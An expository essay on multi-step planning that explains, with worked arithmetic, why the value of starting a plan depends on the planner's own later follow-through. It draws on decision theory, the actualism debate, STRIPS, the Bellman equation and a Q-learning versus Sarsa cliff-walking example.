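# Why multi-step plans depend on the planner's own future actions, and what continuity of self has to do with it

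## Plans, steps and the agent who must carry them out

A plan is a set of actions, ordered in time, that an agent chooses because it expects them together to bring about a goal. Each action is a step, and the goal is a state of affairs the agent wants. An agent is anything that selects actions and acts on the world, such as a person, an animal or a machine. Decision theorists study which plans are worth adopting. Philosophers of action study what it is to have a plan and stick to it, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) write programs that find and execute plans.

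An agent seldom reaches its goal in a single action, so the right thing to do now depends on what the agent will do later. Poole and Mackworth (2023) open *Deterministic Planning*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence, with this point. A person deciding whether to take the first step of a plan therefore needs some view about the later steps, which are that person's own future actions.

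### Steps that are useless alone

A farmer who wants water close to her house decides to dig a well. She has to dig the shaft, line it with stone so that the walls hold, and fit a pump, because the water lies too deep to raise by hand. An unlined shaft caves in after a few wet weeks. Lining it will make it last for years, but she gets no water until she fits the pump.

These steps depend on one another because one step can create the conditions another needs. AI researchers usually describe an action by its precondition, which is what must hold before the agent can perform it, and its effect, which is the state that results. *Planning with Certainty*, a chapter from an earlier edition of the same textbook, gives the example of a robot that cannot pick up an object unless it is near it. The farmer likewise has to dig the shaft before lining it. In *Levels of Mental Activities* (2005), a draft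 chapter of his book *The Emotion Machine*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky similarly describes a plan as a chain of rules of the form "if the situation is this and I do that, then this follows", where the result of each rule is the starting situation for the next. In his example, a child who wants to build an arch from three blocks imagines standing the two short ones on end, the right distance apart, and then laying the long one across the top.

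Earlier steps also depend on later ones for their purpose. There is no point in digging a well shaft unless someone later lines it and fits the pump. A list of preconditions and effects leaves this out, because digging produces the same hole whether or not anyone lines it.

A plan is linear when its steps form a single chain and each step is useless unless the agent also takes the next one. Digging the well is a linear plan. Carrying water up from the river in a bucket is not, even if the farmer decides in advance on ten trips, because if she stops after four she still has four buckets of water. *The Structures of Temporally Extended Agents* (Ferrero, 2022) describes an even simpler case, a pigeon pecking at seeds. The pigeon cares only about the seed in front of it, but each peck feeds it a little, and together the pecks benefit it well after the meal is over. The pigeon can do this without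 any idea of foraging as something that takes time, but the farmer can't dig a well without thinking beyond the next step.

AI researchers also use the word "linear" more loosely. In *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents*, the philosopher John Pollock (2003) calls a plan linear if its steps come in one fixed order and nonlinear if it leaves some of the order open. Putting on shoes and socks is nonlinear in this sense, because each sock has to go on before its shoe but either foot can come first. Steps can follow one another and still be useful individually, as with the ten trips to the river, each of which brings home water. The well is a hard case because its early steps are useless by themselves, and that is the sense of "linear" that bears on what a planner must expect of itself.

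Few real plans are linear from end to end. The farmer might store potatoes in a dry shaft for a season, and a student who leaves a degree halfway through keeps what she has learned. The linear plan is a useful limiting case because it removes every reason for taking the first step except completing the plan.

Whether an agent can adopt such a plan depends on how far ahead it looks. The textbook's section *Agent Design Space* calls this distance the planning horizon and describes an agent that looks only one stage ahead as greedy, or myopic. A dog that turns round and runs when its owner calls is working for a later reward, though probably not one several months away, whereas people work now for a holiday next year. Poole and Mackworth's *Planning with Uncertainty* uses painful tests to show how an action can be worth taking for what it enables later, and an older version of their section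 *Sequential Decisions* adds that supplying information for future actions is often the only reason to perform an action. A doctor who has time for one test before treating a patient has two stages to plan for. If the test is painful, a myopic doctor would never order it, while a far-sighted doctor would order it only if somebody were going to act on the result, because otherwise the patient would suffer without benefit.

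### Fixed sequences and policies

The plan for the well, as described so far, is a fixed sequence of digging, lining and fitting the pump. A fixed sequence is enough only under simplifying assumptions. *Deterministic Planning* assumes that the agent is alone, that it can predict what each of its actions will do, that nothing outside its control changes the environment, and that it can see the whole current state. Under those assumptions, the agent can work out every step before taking the first. The paper does not include the assumption that the agent will then carry out the sequence.

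A real farmer digging a well may hit rock four metres down. An agent that does not know everything in advance needs a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation it might meet. *Sequential Decisions* gives the standard small example of an umbrella and a weather forecast. If the forecast can only be "rainy" or "fair", there are four policies: always take the umbrella, never take it, take it only when the forecast is rainy, or take it only when the forecast is fair. The first two are fixed actions, which are policies that ignore what the agent observes. The farmer's policy might be to dig, to move ten paces east and start again if she hits rock, and to line the shaft once she reaches water.

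A plan with contingencies falls between the two. In Pollock's example, a driver who does not know whether a road is under construction prepares both routes and chooses between them on the day. Pollock also argues that even a simple linear plan has hidden conditions. Adopting it means adopting a policy of trying the first step if one can, then trying the second if one can and has tried the first, and so on.

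Under these conditions, the plan lapses if the farmer is unable to try a step, for example because the stone for lining the shaft never arrives. The conditions do not cover a farmer who has the stone and could lay it but stays indoors. On Pollock's definition, someone who tries to execute a linear plan *will* try each later step if able to, so a person who stops while still able to continue has not tried to execute the plan at all. This definition is reasonable, but it means that whether the farmer is executing a plan on Monday or merely digging a hole depends partly on what she does on Friday.

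A policy depends on the planner's future actions, as a sequence of steps does. It covers more situations, but in each of them somebody has to follow the rule when the time comes.

### What a plan is worth

Decision theorists compare plans with uncertain results by their expected value. The expected value of an action is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In *Planning Agents*, Pollock describes the same calculation for plans in everyday terms. He says people discount the value of the goal by the chance of reaching it, weigh that against the expected cost, and compare the result with what rival plans offer.

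Suppose a working well is worth 5,000 dollars to the farmer and the whole job costs 2,000. There is a 70 per cent chance that the water is fit to drink, which she can discover only by pumping some up. If bad water is worth nothing to her, the expected value in dollars is

0.7 × 5,000 + 0.3 × 0 − 2,000 = 1,500.

She will end up either 3,000 dollars ahead or 2,000 behind, and 1,500 is the average she would gain over many such wells. By this measure, digging is the best choice unless another plan, such as running a pipe from a neighbour's spring, has a higher average.

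The 70 per cent figure concerns the water, and the calculation does not include the chance that the farmer will lose heart with the shaft half dug. Pollock observes that researchers who apply decision theory to plans normally equate a plan's expected value with the expected value of executing every action in the prescribed order. The plan is therefore worth 1,500 dollars if she sees it through, but starting it is worth less if she may stop partway.

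Classical decision theory evaluates actions one at a time and recommends whichever has the highest expected value. Pollock rejects this, arguing that agents must often choose actions in groups, and that a single action is then rational because it belongs to a rationally chosen plan. The two views can conflict, since a good plan may include an action that would not be the best choice when judged alone.

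Digging a hole looks like such an action, but a defender of the classical theory can count the lining and the pump among the consequences of digging, which makes digging a good choice too. This reply depends on predicting that the farmer will line the shaft and fit the pump. Pollock's view seems to avoid the prediction, because the farmer chooses all the steps together as a package. But if she chooses the package on Monday, she still has to carry out the remaining steps on Friday.

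### Acting only in the present

An agent can act only in the present. Ferrero describes this as a limit on what he calls executive powers. An agent always exercises these powers at a particular time, and can bring about later events only indirectly, through a chain of causes or through somebody's later actions. On Monday the farmer can dig, order the stone, or promise a neighbour water by the end of the month, but she cannot do Friday's work of laying the stones.

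Ferrero extends this limit to the mind. A person can form, revise or drop a belief or an intention only in the present. When the farmer decides on Monday to line the shaft, she forms an intention that she may or may not still have on Friday.

To show how much planning depends on the planner's future actions, Ferrero imagines an agent that exists for a single moment but can foresee distant events and care about them. Such an agent could make plans of a sort, but they would be what he calls "ballistic", like a shot that nobody can steer once it is fired. The plan would guide its maker only once, at the launch. After that, its success would depend on processes already in motion and on other momentary agents, who might find the plan and follow it. They might also complete it by accident while acting for their own reasons.

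People are better placed than this, since the farmer will still be there on Friday and can guide the work herself. But Ferrero doubts that lasting longer is enough to solve the problem. On Friday the farmer will again be able to act only in the present, and on Monday she has no direct control over what she will do then.

A future self is the same agent at a later time, considered as the one who will then choose. If a farmer plans on Monday to lay stones on Friday, her future self is the farmer on Friday, who can make Friday's choices. The phrase does not have to mean a second person. Ferrero uses the term "temporal self", which he distinguishes from the "time-slices" of metaphysics, static cross-sections of a thing with almost no duration. A temporal self lasts about as long as the felt present and moves forward in time. These definitions don't explain what makes the farmer on Friday the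 same person as the farmer on Monday. Theories of personal identity disagree about that, but under any of them the farmer on Friday lays the stones.

She will also have more to decide than a list of steps suggests. In *Planning Agents* Pollock describes going to the kitchen to make an espresso. He plans to walk to the door, cross to the machine and prepare the coffee. He does not plan where to put his feet, and he may wait until he is at the counter to decide, perhaps on a whim, whether to grind the beans or fill the boiler first. Pollock regards this vagueness as good policy, because an agent keeps learning as it goes and a loose plan is easier to fit around new information. It also means that when an agent adopts a plan, much of the plan consists of decisions its future self still has to make.

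The risk of quitting partway is small with coffee, but longer plans often fail this way. Minsky remarks in *Attachment and Goals*, an early draft of another chapter of *The Emotion Machine*, that a ten-step plan does little good to someone who quits at step three. He adds that everyone knows people who make clever plans but rarely carry them out. Such people may choose the right steps, put them in the right order and judge the odds correctly, yet be wrong about what their future self will do. The farmer lifting her first spadeful of earth could make the same mistake. She is relying on herself to line the shaft and fit the pump on a later day, when she will be free to do something else.

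## The argument from useless steps to a forecast of one's own actions

Anyone who starts a linear plan relies on its later steps. In the argument for this, A is digging the shaft, B is lining it and C is fitting the pump.

1. The goal requires A, B and C, and the three together are enough for it. A has a cost, and it brings the agent nothing unless B and C follow.
2. Taking A does not settle whether B and C will follow. The agent settles that later, by choosing to take them or not.
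3. Therefore, what A is worth depends on how likely the agent is to choose B and then C.
4. The agent decides whether to take A by working out what A is worth.
5. Therefore, to decide about A, the agent needs a forecast of its own later actions.

Lines 1, 2 and 4 are the premises and line 5 is the conclusion. Line 1 only describes a linear plan. Line 2 reflects the fact that an agent can act only in the present, and some formal models assume this. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016), for example, puts a different copy of the agent in charge of each period. Each copy makes its own decision, sometimes with a mistaken belief about what the next one will do. Most of the disagreement concerns line 4.

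The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2002) gave nearly the same argument in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, where he asked when an AI program could properly call itself "I". He answered that this requires some task in which modelling itself differs from modelling another program just like it, and his example was planning. If actions A, B and C are each necessary for a goal and together sufficient, he wrote, "action A is useless unless it is followed by actions B and C", so A is desirable only if the planner predicts that B and C will follow.

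Line 4 comes from his account of goals in the same chapter. In that account, an event's value is its value in itself plus the value of each later event it may lead to, weighted by that event's probability. The digging therefore gets its value from the lining, the lining from the pump and the pump from the water. If the planner expects never to fit the pump, the digging gets no value from the later steps.

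He later lost faith in the chapter. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he recalls writing it in 2002, five years before it was published, and admits that he thought he was writing about AI when he was writing about the evolutionary psychology of human intelligence. The argument about A, B and C does not depend on anything peculiar to human brains, so his change of mind does not undermine it.

A year before that chapter, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) used an example with the same structure. An AI wants to type the word "friendly" and plans to do it letter by letter. After the "r", some outside cause inserts a "q". Unless the AI has a particular reason to think "frqendly" is an improvement, it deletes the stray letter and carries on. Yudkowsky uses the example to discuss repairing a plan and doesn't ask whether the AI can count on itself to keep typing, so the argument itself first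 appears in the later chapter. But the word is a good example of a linear plan, since an "f" alone is no use to an AI that wants the whole word. It also shows that following through can require more than performing the listed steps, because an AI that types the first letter is relying on itself to type seven more and to correct whatever goes wrong in between.

### What starting is worth

The argument leaves open how likely the later steps have to be, and a little arithmetic settles that. Suppose the three steps cost c1, c2 and c3, and the finished job is worth V. Let q2 be the chance that the agent takes the second step, given that it has taken the first, and q3 the chance that it takes the third, given that it has taken the first two. These are the plan's follow-through probabilities. There is no q1, because whether to take the first step is what the agent is now deciding. Then

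value of starting = −c1 + q2(−c2 + q3(−c3 + V)).

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. An agent that has taken two steps can take the third at a cost of c3 and receive V. After only one step, it must incur c2 to have a chance q3 of gaining V − c3. At the beginning, it must incur c1 to have a chance q2 of taking the second step. The later costs are inside the brackets because an agent that gives up does not incur them. V can be an average over things the agent does not control, such as whether the farmer's water is fit to drink.

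For example, a job might have three steps, each worth −2, and a result worth 20. If the agent is certain to continue after each step, starting is worth −2 + (−2 + (−2 + 20)) = 14. If its chance of continuing is one half each time, starting is worth −2 + 0.5(−2 + 0.5 × 18) = 1.5. If the chance is q each time, starting is worth −2 − 2q + 18q², which is zero when q is about 0.39.

| Chance of going on at each stage | Chance of finishing | Value of starting |
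|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 14 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 10.8 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 5.4 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 1.5 |
| 0.39 | 15% | about 0 |
| 0.3 | 9% | −1.0 |

An agent that is fairly reliable at each step can still be unreliable over a long plan. If someone has a 90 per cent chance of continuing after each step, then once she has taken the first step of a ten-step plan, she has only about a 39 per cent chance of finishing it.

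When an agent is likely to quit also matters. Suppose one agent has a 25 per cent chance of taking the second step and will certainly take the third if she does, while another will certainly take the second step but then has a 25 per cent chance of taking the third. Each finishes one time in four. Starting is worth 2 to the early quitter but only 0.5 to the late quitter, because the late quitter usually bears the burden of the second step without finishing.

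The break-even point of 0.39 applies when the alternative is to do nothing. If the agent could use the same time to do something worth 5, the three-step job is better only when q is above about 0.68.

As Pollock observed, researchers who apply decision theory to plans usually calculate the value of carrying out every step, which here is 14. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) defines an agent that makes the other calculation. The agent uses a single model to predict both its surroundings and its own behaviour. It values a present action by running the model forward, so the value depends on the later actions it expects to take, whether or not they are the best available. If the model predicts an even chance of stopping at each stage of the small job, the agent will value the first step at 1.5.

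### Depending, estimating and believing

One could draw three different conclusions from the example of the well, but the premises do not support all of them. The first is that the value of starting depends on what the agent does later. The second is that the planner must have some estimate of what it will do later. The third is that the planner must believe it will carry the plan through.

Lines 1 and 2 are enough to prove that the value depends on later action, whether or not the planner thinks about it. Suppose someone is sure she will finish the small job, but her real chance of continuing at each stage is 0.3. She expects to gain 14, but over many such jobs she will lose about 1 per job on average. Her confidence affects the result only if it makes her more likely to continue.

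The argument needs line 4 to show that the planner must hold an estimate, because only an agent that works out what a step is worth has any use for one. A person who digs on impulse holds no estimate, and neither does a program that assumes it will complete every plan it finds. Yudkowsky concedes, in the passage that contains the argument, that a planner can make complex plans without modeling itself. He says many classical AI programs rely on "programmatic assumptions" instead, and people usually take their own follow-through for granted. Such an assumption does no harm as long as the true probabilities of following through are close to 1.

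In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) write that to make long-term plans, agents need to be able to model how they will act in the future and to have a certain kind of trust in their future goals and reasoning. Taken literally, this is too strong, because a program with a built-in assumption about its future actions can produce a long plan and execute it. The requirement seems right for an agent that chooses steps by their expected results and has some real chance of stopping halfway, because it will misjudge its plans if it has no estimate of that chance.

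The estimate can be rough. Demski and Garrabrant mention a driver who plans a route through a new city without planning each step, trusting her future self to work out the rest. In the small job, an agent comparing the plan with doing nothing needs to know only whether its chance of continuing is above or below 0.39. If that chance is clearly between 0.6 and 0.9, a more exact figure would not change the decision. The agent also doesn't have to predict whether it will take the first step. The follow-through probabilities concern what it would do after starting, so it can estimate them before it decides whether to start.

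The strongest claim, that the planner must believe it will carry the plan through, is false. If the agent has a one-half chance of completing each stage, it has a one-in-four chance of finishing. An agent that knows this should expect to quit, but starting is still worth 1.5. Similarly, many people start writing a novel because finishing would mean so much to them, even though they think they will probably abandon it.

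Belief in success matters more when the margin is thin. If the finished job is worth 7 instead of 20, starting is worth 1 when the agent is certain to follow through, and the plan breaks even only when q is about 0.86. The agent would then need about a 75 per cent chance of finishing, which most people would call believing that it will finish. Some philosophers also think that nobody can intend to do what they do not believe they will do. If so, the belief would be required for a different reason, but that claim about intention needs its own defence.

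The planner cannot start for the sake of the goal while certain that it will stop. If q2 is zero, the agent loses 2 on the first step and gains nothing. If only q3 is zero, it may waste the second step too. Yudkowsky's wording, on which A is desirable only if the planner predicts B and C, is slightly too strong if "predicts" means "expects". His own definition of worth weights later events by their probability, so a high enough chance of B and C is sufficient.

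### Could and would

Some moral philosophers reject line 4, and they were discussing this kind of case long before AI researchers were. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) describes an example that Harold Zellner published in 1972. The best thing Tom can do is to travel to campus and teach his classes. The second best is to stay behind and lend his car to two people who want to go on a date. The worst is to travel to campus and skip his classes, which is what he would do if he went.

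The standard version is Holly Smith's, from 1978. A student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper before a job talk. If the professor agrees and writes the review, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, someone else will give mediocre comments and the offer will be second-rate. If she agrees but doesn't write the review, there will be no offer. She can write the review, but if she agreed to, she wouldn't.

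Actualists think she ought to decline, because what she would do after agreeing bears on whether she should agree. Possibilists think she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action she could take. They grant that agreeing would turn out badly, so they can accept line 3 of the argument, but they deny that her future failure can excuse her from the first step of the best plan. They think she ought to agree and write the review, and that she has at most a conditional duty to decline, given that she is not going to write it.

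Whatever its merits in ethics, this is hard to accept as advice about one's own interests. Christopher Woodard gives the example of a woman with a fear of flying who would do best to buy a plane ticket and use it, but who would not board the plane if she bought one. He finds it hard to believe that this is irrelevant to whether she should buy the ticket. The possibilist Michael Zimmerman replies that what matters here, as in moral cases, is what she can control, and she can control both the buying and the boarding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that intuitions about such cases are mixed. But even if Zimmerman is right, she would lose the price of the ticket if she bought it and didn't board, so a planner deciding whether to spend the money has to predict whether she would board.

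Part of the dispute is about what it means to be able to carry out a plan. In one sense, the woman can take the flight if she can buy the ticket now and would then be able to board. In a stricter sense, which Smith came to prefer, she can take the flight only if wanting now to board later would result in her boarding. A person may be able to take each step in turn but unable to ensure today that she will take them all.

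Sometimes, though, she can do something today that makes the later steps more likely. Suppose an agent facing the small job has an even chance of continuing at each stage, and a promise to a neighbour would subtract 1 from the plan's value but raise both chances to 0.8. Making the promise and starting would be worth about 6.9, compared with 1.5 without the promise. An agent that assumed it was certain to finish would see no reason to make the promise.

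Philosophers usually set up these cases by stipulating what the agent would do. A planner seldom knows that about itself, and if its future choices are free and still open, there may not yet be a fact about what it would do. *Probabilism* offers an answer to the dispute that allows for an open future. The formula does not need a settled fact either, because it uses chances. If the first-rate offer is scored as 10, the second-rate one as 4 and no offer as 0, Procrastinate does better by agreeing when her chance of writing the review is above 40 per cent, and by declining when it is below.

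### Choosing the whole plan at once

One can also resist line 4 by denying that the first step has a value of its own. In *Against Optimality*, Pollock describes an agent that has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver in a one-ton truck. Loading both at once risks damaging the springs. If the agent compares only single trips, the overloaded one can still come out best, since every other trip leaves half the cargo behind. But if there is time, making two trips may be better. Pollock suggests that an action like taking the gold alone may not have a well-defined expected value in isolation.

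An agent that chooses the whole plan still needs to forecast its own actions, because taking the gold alone is better than overloading the truck only if the agent later goes back for the silver.

Another of his papers, *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence* (Pollock 2002), explains why the risk is easy to miss. Pollock imagines choosing between going to a movie and staying at home with a book. The only way to get to the movie is by bus, and there is a 50 per cent chance that the drivers are on strike. The usual expected value of going to the movie averages what might happen if one goes, so the chance of a strike doesn't affect it. Pollock argues that this way of choosing is reasonable only for actions that the agent can perform infallibly, and that no ordinary action is like that.

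Decision analysts avoid this problem by evaluating *trying* to go to the movie, which makes the strike one of the things that might happen. The same approach works for plans. The value of *completing* the small job is 14, and the formula gives the value of *starting* it. Pollock's moviegoer might be unable to go, whereas a farmer who gives up may still be able to continue, but in both cases the expected benefit is smaller because the later action may not happen.

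### Steps that pay, machines and other people

A planner relies less on a forecast of her own actions when the early steps bring benefits of their own, but she can decide to start without one only if those benefits cover the cost. Suppose the farmer can sell the clay she digs out of the shaft, and digging costs 2, as in the small job. If the clay fetches 1, she still needs some prospect of finishing, but the break-even chance at each stage falls from 0.39 to about 0.30. If it fetches 3, she has reason to dig even if she is certain to stop after the first step. Line 1 then no longer holds, because the plan is no longer linear. She may still need the forecast to compare the well with a rival plan.

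In other plans, one action sets off a process that does the rest. Making coffee, as Pollock describes it, means putting water and coffee in the pot, turning it on, waiting and then pouring. Nobody has to decide to brew the coffee once the machine is on. The person who switches it on has to forecast what the machine will do, and her own actions only as far as the pouring. If the machine also filled the cup, she would have nothing to forecast about herself, unless she might change her mind and switch it off. Line 2 fails here because the first action does settle the later ones. The formula still applies, with the machine's reliability in place of the agent's.

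Skill has a similar effect. Yudkowsky says he can type "hello world" without complex planning because his motor system handles the details, and that a single keystroke is an action for him but might be a goal for a novice. A practised typist could write "friendly" as one action, while the AI that plans it letter by letter has to count on itself to take seven more steps after the first. So the number of its own actions an agent has to forecast depends partly on how much it can do without making a new decision.

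The farmer might dig the shaft and leave the lining and the pump to her daughter. The digging is just as useless without them, and the arithmetic is the same, except that q2 and q3 are now the chances that the daughter will do those steps. A planner therefore needs to forecast the actions of whoever will take the later steps. This is a forecast of the planner's own actions only when the planner will take those steps.

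Demski and Garrabrant consider this difference small. They argue that an agent that is part of its world has no privileged relation to its future self, which is "just another part of the environment". They see no deep difference between building a successor that shares one's goals and making sure that one's own goals stay the same. Yudkowsky thinks there is a difference, and he illustrates it with two similar AIs, Aisa and Aileen. Aisa has to model Aileen to predict what Aileen will do, but it selects its own future actions, so it can also plan them. Similarly, the farmer can ask her daughter whether she means to fit the pump, but if the farmer asks herself the same question, there may be no answer until she decides.

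## Planners with follow-through built in

Most planning programs find a sequence of actions, which their programmers have arranged to run. In this programmatic planning, the planner has no beliefs about its own later choices, and so no equivalent of the farmer's question to herself. In reflective planning, the planner represents its later choices, and its expectations about them affect what it does now. The contrast comes from Yudkowsky, who wrote of "programmatic assumptions" "in place of reflective reasoning" but defined neither term. He had earlier used "programmatic" differently in *Creating Friendly AI*, for the fixed rules by which some people hope to constrain an AI's goals.

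### A planner and an executor

The classic programmatic planner is STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) designed it for a robot that moves about and rearranges objects. The program keeps a world model, a set of logical statements about where the robot is, where the boxes are and so on. It represents each action the robot can take as an operator, with a precondition and two lists of effects. One list contains the statements that the action makes true, and the other contains those to delete because they may no longer hold.

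Suppose the robot is at place a, a box is at place c, and the goal is to have a box at place b. STRIPS checks whether the goal already follows from the model. It doesn't, so the program searches for an operator that would reduce the difference between the model and the goal, and finds "push the box from c to b". The precondition of pushing is that the robot and the box are both at c, so getting the robot to c becomes a subproblem, which "go from a to c" solves. Applying that operator deletes the statement that the robot is at a and adds one that it is at c. The program can then apply the pushing operator, after which the goal follows from the model, so the plan is to go to c and then push the box to b.

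All this happens before the robot moves. Nilsson and Fikes distinguish applying an operator, which changes the model during planning, from executing the corresponding routine, which moves the robot. The plan is linear, since going to c achieves nothing unless the robot then pushes the box, but STRIPS doesn't estimate the chance that it will. The model represents the robot as something with a position. Yudkowsky remarks that a symbol for "hamburger" gives a program no knowledge of hamburgers. Similarly, a symbol for the robot's position carries no information about what the robot will do next.

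The omission is easier to see in an earlier system by Green, which Nilsson and Fikes describe and set out to improve on. Green treated planning as theorem proving. To get box B to place b, the program tries to prove that there is a state in which B is at b. If the proof is constructive, meaning that it produces an example of the thing it proves to exist, it yields a chain of operators leading from the initial state to the goal, and that chain is the plan. The proof shows that the robot could reach the goal, but not whether the robot would go on to push the box after crossing the room.

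*Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) describes PLANEX1, a separate program that carries out the action sequences STRIPS produces. PLANEX1 executes only the part of the plan still needed for the task, so a robot already beside the box does not have to go there first. It can also repeat part of a plan. Follow-through is likely because the programmers connected the two programs. If someone disconnected PLANEX1, STRIPS would still produce the same plans, but none would be carried out.

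Fikes, Hart and Nilsson built follow-through in more deeply in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*. Their system replaces the specific places and objects in a finished plan with variables and stores the result in a format they call a triangle table. STRIPS can then use all or part of the stored plan as a single action when solving a later problem. If "fetch a box" is a single action, the new plan has no point between walking to the box and pushing it at which the robot might stop.

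### The maximum in the Bellman equation

STRIPS looks for a sequence that reaches the goal. Planners that also weigh costs and chances usually rely on the Bellman equation, which the mathematician Richard Bellman popularised in the 1950s. It defines the value of a state, v(s), as the most that the agent can expect to gain from that state onwards:

v(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ].

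Here a is an action available in state s, and r(s, a) is the immediate reward the agent can expect from it, with penalties counted as negative rewards. p(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the action leads to state s′, and the sum runs over all the states it might lead to. "Max over a" means the agent takes the action that makes the bracket largest. Many versions also multiply v(s′) by a discount factor just below 1, so later rewards count for less.

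The value function v appears on both sides of the equation. The value of the next state, v(s′), is itself a maximum over the actions available there, and so on until the task ends. An agent that uses the equation to choose today's action therefore assumes that its future self will take the best action in every state it might reach, judged by the rewards and probabilities it uses today.

In the small job with three steps, where the agent may stop at any point, the equation gives

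value of starting = −c1 + max(0, −c2 + max(0, −c3 + V)).

The earlier formula for the same job was −c1 + q2(−c2 + q3(−c3 + V)). The new formula replaces each follow-through probability with a maximum. Where continuing is worth more than stopping, the maximum has the same effect as setting q to 1, and where it is worth less, the same effect as setting q to 0. The planner now needs to know only the costs and the payoff, whereas the earlier formula also required q2 and q3, which are facts about the agent that someone would have to find out.

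The equation builds in less follow-through than the combination of STRIPS and PLANEX1 does, because it assumes the agent will choose well later, and choosing well sometimes means giving up. Suppose there is an even chance that the agent, after taking the first step of the small job, discovers that the job can't be finished. Starting is then worth −2 + 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 0 = 6. The last term is zero because the agent will stop if it makes that discovery. If it were going to continue anyway and lose another 4, starting would be worth only 4.

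### Why the assumption is usually safe

Backward induction means working out the best last choice first, then the best choice before it, and so on back to the present. In the small job, an agent that has taken two steps can stop and gain nothing more, or spend 2 and receive 20, so continuing is worth 18. Each earlier step also requires spending 2, so continuing after one step is worth 16 and starting is worth 14, as before.

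| Steps completed | Cost still to pay | Value of going on | Value of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 14 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 18 | 0 |

The value of continuing rises with each completed step, because stopping would not recover what the agent has already spent. If the goal stays the same, the agent has more reason to continue at every stage than it had to start. In any linear plan, if V − (c1 + c2 + c3) is above zero and no step has a negative cost, then V − (c2 + c3) and V − c3 are also above zero. A programmer therefore doesn't have to add a rule about finishing what one has started. Backward induction predicts that the agent will complete the plan even if it chooses afresh at each step, without giving weight to its earlier choice.

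When a job brings in money before it is finished, the remaining steps can lose money even though the job as a whole makes a profit. Say the first step costs $2 and brings in $10, and the other two cost $2 each and bring in $3 at the end. Completing the job earns $7, but stopping after the first step earns $8. An agent that adopted the three-step plan would therefore abandon it after the first step. An agent using backward induction would plan from the beginning to take one step and stop, and its future self would agree.

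Bellman's principle of optimality states this in general: the remainder of a best plan is itself a best plan from the point where it begins. The proof is short. Suppose that halfway through the plan there were a better way to continue. The agent could have put that continuation into the original plan and improved it, so the original plan was not the best one after all. The proof needs the agent to judge continuations halfway through by the standard it used at the start, and it also takes for granted that the agent then does what it judges best. Spelled out, this gives four conditions, which have to hold whenever a later step falls due:

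1. The agent still has the same goal.
2. It has the same beliefs about the world, except for anything it has learned in a way the plan allowed for.
3. It can tell which step is due.
4. It can perform that step.

Early work on robots met these conditions partly by restricting the problem. *Some New Directions in Robot Problem Solving* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) noted that research had concentrated for several years on plans that people might one day call "simple", which were linear sequences of actions by a single robot with a single goal in a static environment. A robot with only one goal has no other goal to switch to, and in a static environment few events will make its beliefs false. STRIPS operators have a similar restriction. Any statement that an operator does not mention stays in the model, so when the robot moves, the model keeps the boxes where they were. The program therefore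 does not have to prove repeatedly that nothing else has changed, but the model will be wrong if a person carries a box away while the robot is crossing the room.

The forecast of 14 can fail in several ways if the agent is less sheltered from change. After the first step of the small job, the remaining work will still subtract 4 from what the agent gains. If the agent now values the result at less than 4, it will stop. Preference changes like this one need separate treatment. The agent will also stop if it still values the result at 20 but now thinks its chance of getting it is below one in five. In both cases, it has lost 2 on the first step. A discovery that the plan already provides for doesn't make the agent abandon the plan. For example, when the farmer hits rock and moves ten paces east, she is still following her policy.

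How an agent can tell which step is due depends on the form of the plan. A program that runs through a fixed list has to keep its place, and a robot that loses its place may start pushing before it has reached the box. A policy requires no record of past steps, because it gives an action for each state, but the agent has to recognise the state it is in. Triangle tables, which Fikes and colleagues use for both planning and execution, also avoid relying on a step count alone. They record what each remaining step requires, so the system can compare those requirements with the world and work out where to resume.

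An agent may also be unable to perform a step, for example because a motor is broken or, less obviously, because its actions do not always follow from its own calculations.

### Walking along a cliff

A standard experiment in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error which actions bring reward, shows what happens to such an agent. The program moves a marker around a grid, usually with four rows and twelve columns. The marker starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right. The ten squares between them are a cliff. Each move up, down, left or right has a reward of −1, except that stepping onto the cliff has a reward of −100 and sends the marker back to the start. The shortest safe route goes up one row, along the edge of the cliff and down to the goal, which takes 13 moves, while going along the top row takes 17.

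The program usually makes the move it currently rates highest, but with a probability of 0.1 it picks a move at random. This exploration lets it keep trying moves it may have underrated. On a square at the edge, one of the four moves leads over the cliff, so the chance of falling is 0.1 × 0.25, or 2.5 per cent, at each move. With ten such squares to cross, more than a fifth of walks along the edge end in a fall.

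The experiment compares two learning methods, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both keep an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward to come if the program makes move a on square s. After each move they shift this estimate part of the way towards a target:

Q-learning: R + max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: R + Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the move the program really makes next.

R is the reward the program has just received and s′ is the square it has reached. Q-learning's target uses Bellman's maximum, so it values each square as if all later moves will be the best ones. Sarsa (short for state, action, reward, state, action) values a square by the moves that actually follow, including random ones.

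Q-learning learns the path along the edge and occasionally falls off because it continues to explore. Sarsa learns a longer, safer path through the upper part of the grid and collects more reward per attempt during learning, even though Q-learning has found the values of the best possible policy.

A rough calculation explains the difference. Along the edge, the program has a 2.5 per cent chance of losing 100 on each move, so it loses an average of 2.5 per move, or about 25 over the ten squares. The detour along the top row adds only four moves. Q-learning leaves out the expected loss of 25 because it evaluates each move as if the program's future self would always make the best move, and so never step off the edge.

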